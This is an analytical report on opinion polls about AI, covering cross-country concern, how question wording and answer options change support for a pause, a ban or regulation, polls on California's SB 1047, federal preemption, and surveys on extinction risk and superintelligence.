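Several countries fit a pattern in which concern about AI is lower where trust in government is higher. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and concern was low in both countries. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to do so, and 47% of Greeks were more concerned than excited about AI. Americans were divided, with 44% trusting their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% distrusting it.

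Other cases fit this pattern poorly. In Indonesia, 74% trusted their country to regulate AI, but concern was close to the median. In Brazil, 54% considered existing safeguards adequate, the seventh-highest share among the 47 countries Gillespie and colleagues studied, yet three quarters were worried. In the United States in 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the country to regulate AI, but the two groups were equally concerned about AI in daily life. Trust may make people more willing to accept AI without making them much less worried about it.

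The evidence is mixed on whether using AI reduces worry. In emerging economies 80% of respondents used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones, which suggests that familiarity reduces worry. Pew found a similar pattern within countries. In South Korea, for example, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But in the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, worry rose even as the share of employees using AI at work grew from 54% to 67%, which suggests that using AI is not enough to reassure people.

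Online samples also make people in emerging economies look more familiar with AI than they are. Gillespie and colleagues place India among the world leaders in using and understanding AI, but Pew, which interviewed Indians face to face, found that fewer than half had heard or read even a little about it. Online surveys miss people without internet access, and in poorer countries they tend to include too many city dwellers and graduates. Half of the respondents in the 47-country survey had a university education. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were more urban than the population in three countries and had slightly too few people over 65 in eight. For India in particular, their results describe people with internet access better than the whole population.

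Expected economic gain is the most convincing explanation for the differences in excitement. Ipsos' 2025 report linked excitement about AI to people's economic outlook, and its 2026 survey found Americans the most likely of 32 nationalities to think AI will make their country's economy worse. Among American workers, 49% said AI had saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62%. Gillespie and colleagues found that 90% of people in emerging economies expected benefits from AI, compared with 79% in advanced ones.

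Fear of losing one's own job explains much less. Ipsos found that American workers were less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them. Among people who had experience with AI, those in emerging economies were more likely to have seen or suffered job losses from it (46%, compared with 34% in advanced economies), but they were also more likely to have seen benefits. Ipsos attributes American pessimism to widespread distrust and a belief that the economy favours the rich and powerful. That could explain how people can find AI useful themselves but expect it to harm the country, though the comparison between countries does not test this explanation.

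South Korea is rich, so low income cannot explain its enthusiasm for AI. It was the only one of the 17 countries where excitement grew between 2022 and 2024, from 57% to 75%. The share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks was also higher there, at 49%, than in any other advanced economy. Expecting gains may have made South Koreans enthusiastic, but people who already like a technology also tend to expect more good from it, and surveys taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

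## Support for regulation, a pause or a ban, and how wording changes it

In nearly every American poll since 2023, more people have favoured restraining AI than have opposed it, but the size of the lead varies widely. In April 2023 YouGov tested how much of the variation comes from the arguments in a question. Technology leaders had just signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In its first poll, YouGov mentioned the letter, its more than 1,000 signers and their fears before asking about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

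Because the question gave only one side, YouGov followed it with an experiment that showed different versions to three random groups. The table adds a survey by Rethink Priorities and one that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, listed in AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023).

| Survey, 2023 | What the question said | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Cited the letter and its signers' fears | 69% | 13% |
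| YouGov, 7–11 April | Gave no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Cited the letter, in the same words as on 3 April | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Cited the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Said "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others disagreed | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | Asked about a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

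(Rethink Priorities gives 58%, not 57%, for YouGov's version without arguments.)

Each group in the experiment had about 333 people, so chance could plausibly explain a difference of up to 7 points between two groups. The largest difference was 4 points. Adding these arguments therefore had no large effect, though the experiment could have missed a small one.

Support for a pause changed more when YouGov repeated a question than when it reworded one. With the original wording, 69% supported a pause on 3 April and 61% did a few days later, a larger drop than chance would explain. In the second poll, YouGov asked about extinction before asking about the pause, but that order would more likely have raised support than lowered it, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

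Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain its lower figure of 51%. YouGov's experiment casts some doubt on this, because mentioning the critics made almost no difference to its results. Rethink Priorities also recruited its respondents on a different platform and let them choose a neutral answer, which 20% did.

Most of these questions did not say who would impose the pause. Rethink Priorities found no clear party difference on the pause, but Democrats favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines more than Republicans did. Rethink Priorities suggested that some people may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily. The AI Policy Institute's question did specify legal enforcement, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one.

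### Slowing down, and whether AI is moving too fast

The answer options affect the results much more than the arguments in the YouGov experiment did. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute reported in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* that 72% of voters preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. The same year, Public First added the option of continuing at around the same pace. AI Impacts lists the result as 33% for slowing down, 39% for the same pace and 11% for accelerating. Many people who choose "slow down" over "speed up" would apparently be content with the current pace.

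A January 2024 survey question presented the arguments that faster AI development would make lives better and economies richer, and that the technology poses safety risks. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% towards speeding up and 29% towards neither. Support for speeding up was unusually high, perhaps because the question described the benefits.

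A person can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to step in, so polls about the pace of development measure something slightly different from support for regulation. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. When AP-NORC asked 2,140 members of its probability panel in September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and about a quarter said the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

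Much of that apparent 15-point rise comes from a difference in how many people gave no opinion. In the AIMS survey, 19% of respondents were uncertain, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 60% in 2023 and 66% in 2026. Because the polls came from different pollsters, a 6-point gap is weak evidence of a change. A YouGov poll for *The Economist* in May 2026 found that over 70% of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026).

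Support for slowing AI was lowest relative to other policies in a small survey co-written by Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (Short and Casper, 2025) asked 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals. Only 38% supported slowing the overall pace of AI development, while each of the other 17 proposals had majority support, including 91% for labelling AI-made content. The sample doesn't represent the whole country, but the same people judged every proposal, so the levels of support can be compared directly. Unlike a labelling rule, slowing AI development overall would also delay uses of AI that people welcome.

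Far fewer people want to speed AI up. In a 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities had about 2,800 adults rate statements from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, and a statement in favour of speeding it up averaged −0.3, close to neutral.

### Choosing between standards, a ban and no rules

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows directly how support for a policy depends on the alternative. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels in June 2026, and most questions made them choose between two stated positions.

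| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 21% when the alternative was standards and 63% when it was no regulation. This 42-point difference is about ten times the largest one in YouGov's experiment. The answers are consistent with each other, because someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose this way in all three questions, and a large share of voters seem to have that order of preference. The 21% is the better estimate of how many people want a ban when a moderate option exists, while the 63% includes people who would accept one to avoid having no rules.

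The 21% figure in effect measures support for a pause with no fixed end, not a permanent ban, because the question described barring systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

The institute found the same pattern for data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban it. The share was 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers.

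### Objections to the institute's polls

The AI Policy Institute has a stake in the results of its polls, because it said at its launch that it wanted to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. Critics of its early polling objected to questions that were several paragraphs long and tended to favour caution. Other questions were short. In its 2023 polls, 62% of respondents still agreed with a short statement that it would be a good thing if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, and 26% disagreed.

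The June 2026 questions are open to a similar objection. The stated purpose of the mandatory standards was to prevent the use of AI to create bioweapons, while the option of no regulation left users responsible for any illegal activity. Few people would turn down protection against bioweapons, so the 78% partly reflects the purpose of the standards. It is weaker evidence of how much cost or delay people would accept to get them.

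The institute also relies on opt-in samples. It responds to doubts about its panel by pointing out that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, with similar results. This is good evidence that the institute's panel was not unusually skewed. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, and repeating the same wording cannot show whether the wording is biased.

In June 2026, the institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78%. Majority support on all eight questions is a better answer to the charge of leading questions, but the institute wrote them all, so polls by organisations without a position on AI are a stronger check.

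### Regulation in other polls

A majority in those polls also favours more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Unlike a question about whether AI needs rules, this one lets people say that existing rules are enough. Even among the small group who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a study by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle for the research organisation RAND, surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 adults and also found very strong support for oversight of the most powerful systems.

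Gallup found a wider margin when it asked people to choose between safety and speed. *What the public really thinks about AI* reports that 80% wanted the government to put "maintaining rules for AI safety and data security" first, and 9% preferred "developing AI capabilities as quickly as possible". The second option is extreme, and the first involves only keeping rules, so the result is weak evidence of demand for new ones. People can also support safety rules without being hostile to AI. The same article cites a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic data firm, in which 40% were optimistic about AI and 36% pessimistic.

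Pollsters can get quite different results with nearly the same question. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices; 55% were in favour and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question and found 70% in favour and 21% against. The two polls used different survey methods, and the open letter came out between them. Differences like these, and not only wording, can change a figure by 15 points.

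The independent polls differ most from the AI Policy Institute's in the size of the gap between parties. In the institute's June 2026 survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards over no regulation. Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, and AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The gap is probably wider in these two polls because people were judging how things are going under a Republican president, while the institute asked what the rules should be. When AP-NORC asked about aims, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

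Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and is worried about catastrophic risks, argues in *AI #138 Part 2* (autumn 2025) that the public reliably wants to regulate AI, but in ways that would go much too far. Polls had found broad support across parties for holding AI companies liable when a chatbot's advice leads to harm. Mowshowitz objects that such strict liability would probably make chatbots impossible to offer, and that people would lose useful medical and legal advice. Mowshowitz does want companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, especially if their systems cause or enable a catastrophe.

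A poll majority should not be treated as a judgment on how a law would work, because respondents rarely see the costs of a rule before they answer. Some also have no settled view, and Rethink Priorities warned that questions on such an unfamiliar topic may pick up "pseudo-opinions". In December 2023 the AI Policy Institute explained the European Union's AI Act to 1,222 voters and then asked whether the EU should pass it. Of those voters, 48% said yes, 13% said no and 39% took neither side.

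### California's SB 1047

In 2024, rival polls on California's Senate Bill 1047 produced opposite results. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Garrison Lovely described several of the polls in The American Prospect.

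| Poll, 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, May | 77% | – |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | 70% | – |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September | 62% | 25% |

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the one poll that found more opposition than support. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full question. According to the question, the bill would create a new state agency and could require "small startup companies" to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they failed to carry out the orders of "state bureaucrats", and companies might leave California. The question included no argument in favour of the bill. The previous question mentioned up to 11 million new jobs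 from AI.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that it had taken the question from the bill's language. But Lovely points out that the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, which excluded nearly every company voters would think of as a small startup.

Supporters of the bill also had an interest in the polls they paid for. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which commissioned the May poll, was one of the bill's sponsors. The most credible figure comes from a September poll, whose questions the AI Policy Institute wrote with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The main question described the bill, then gave the opponents' argument that it would harm open-source AI and concentrate power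 in the industry, and then the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

The order of the arguments probably mattered little. In July, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024) had presented the opponents' case last and found 59% support.

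Support fell when Ball and the institute gave people more reasons to doubt the bill. After a longer set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. After a list of well-known people and groups on each side, 48% agreed more with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. Voters would have seen both the arguments and the names in a real campaign, so the bill's lead might well have shrunk.

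### State laws and preemption

Respondents to the SB 1047 polls were also asked whether states should regulate AI at all. Rosenblatt found that 51% of Californians thought AI safety policy was best handled federally and 25% preferred the state. In Annenberg's national poll, a similar 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead. Opponents of state AI laws could cite these figures to argue for preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws.

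Most people seem to want national rules on AI, but don't want to give up state rules before Congress acts. In the September 2024 poll, 47% said California should lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% said only the federal government should regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let them do so until Congress passed a law, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Even among Republicans, only 20% wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

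### Extinction and superintelligence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 adults and found that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed (*New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 2023). The AI Policy Institute found 70% agreement. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered more, often climate change, while 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

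The AIMS survey includes three statements in favour of bans: on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on developing sentient AI (*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, 2025). Because all three favour a ban, acquiescence (the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says) could raise support for them. The survey's questions on slowing AI include a statement against regulation, which helps to offset this effect.

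Pollsters have also asked whether superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, should be developed only once certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. About three quarters wanted strong regulation of AI, like the oversight of medicines, and a majority did not support developing even human-level AI until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such limits, but in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 82% also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

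The condition makes these statements easy to accept. People can agree whether they expect proof of safety within a year, which would mean a short delay, or never, which would mean a permanent ban. In the same June 2026 poll, far fewer people chose the temporary ban when they could choose mandatory standards, a milder policy, instead. That ban was also broader, since it covered any system more powerful than today's.
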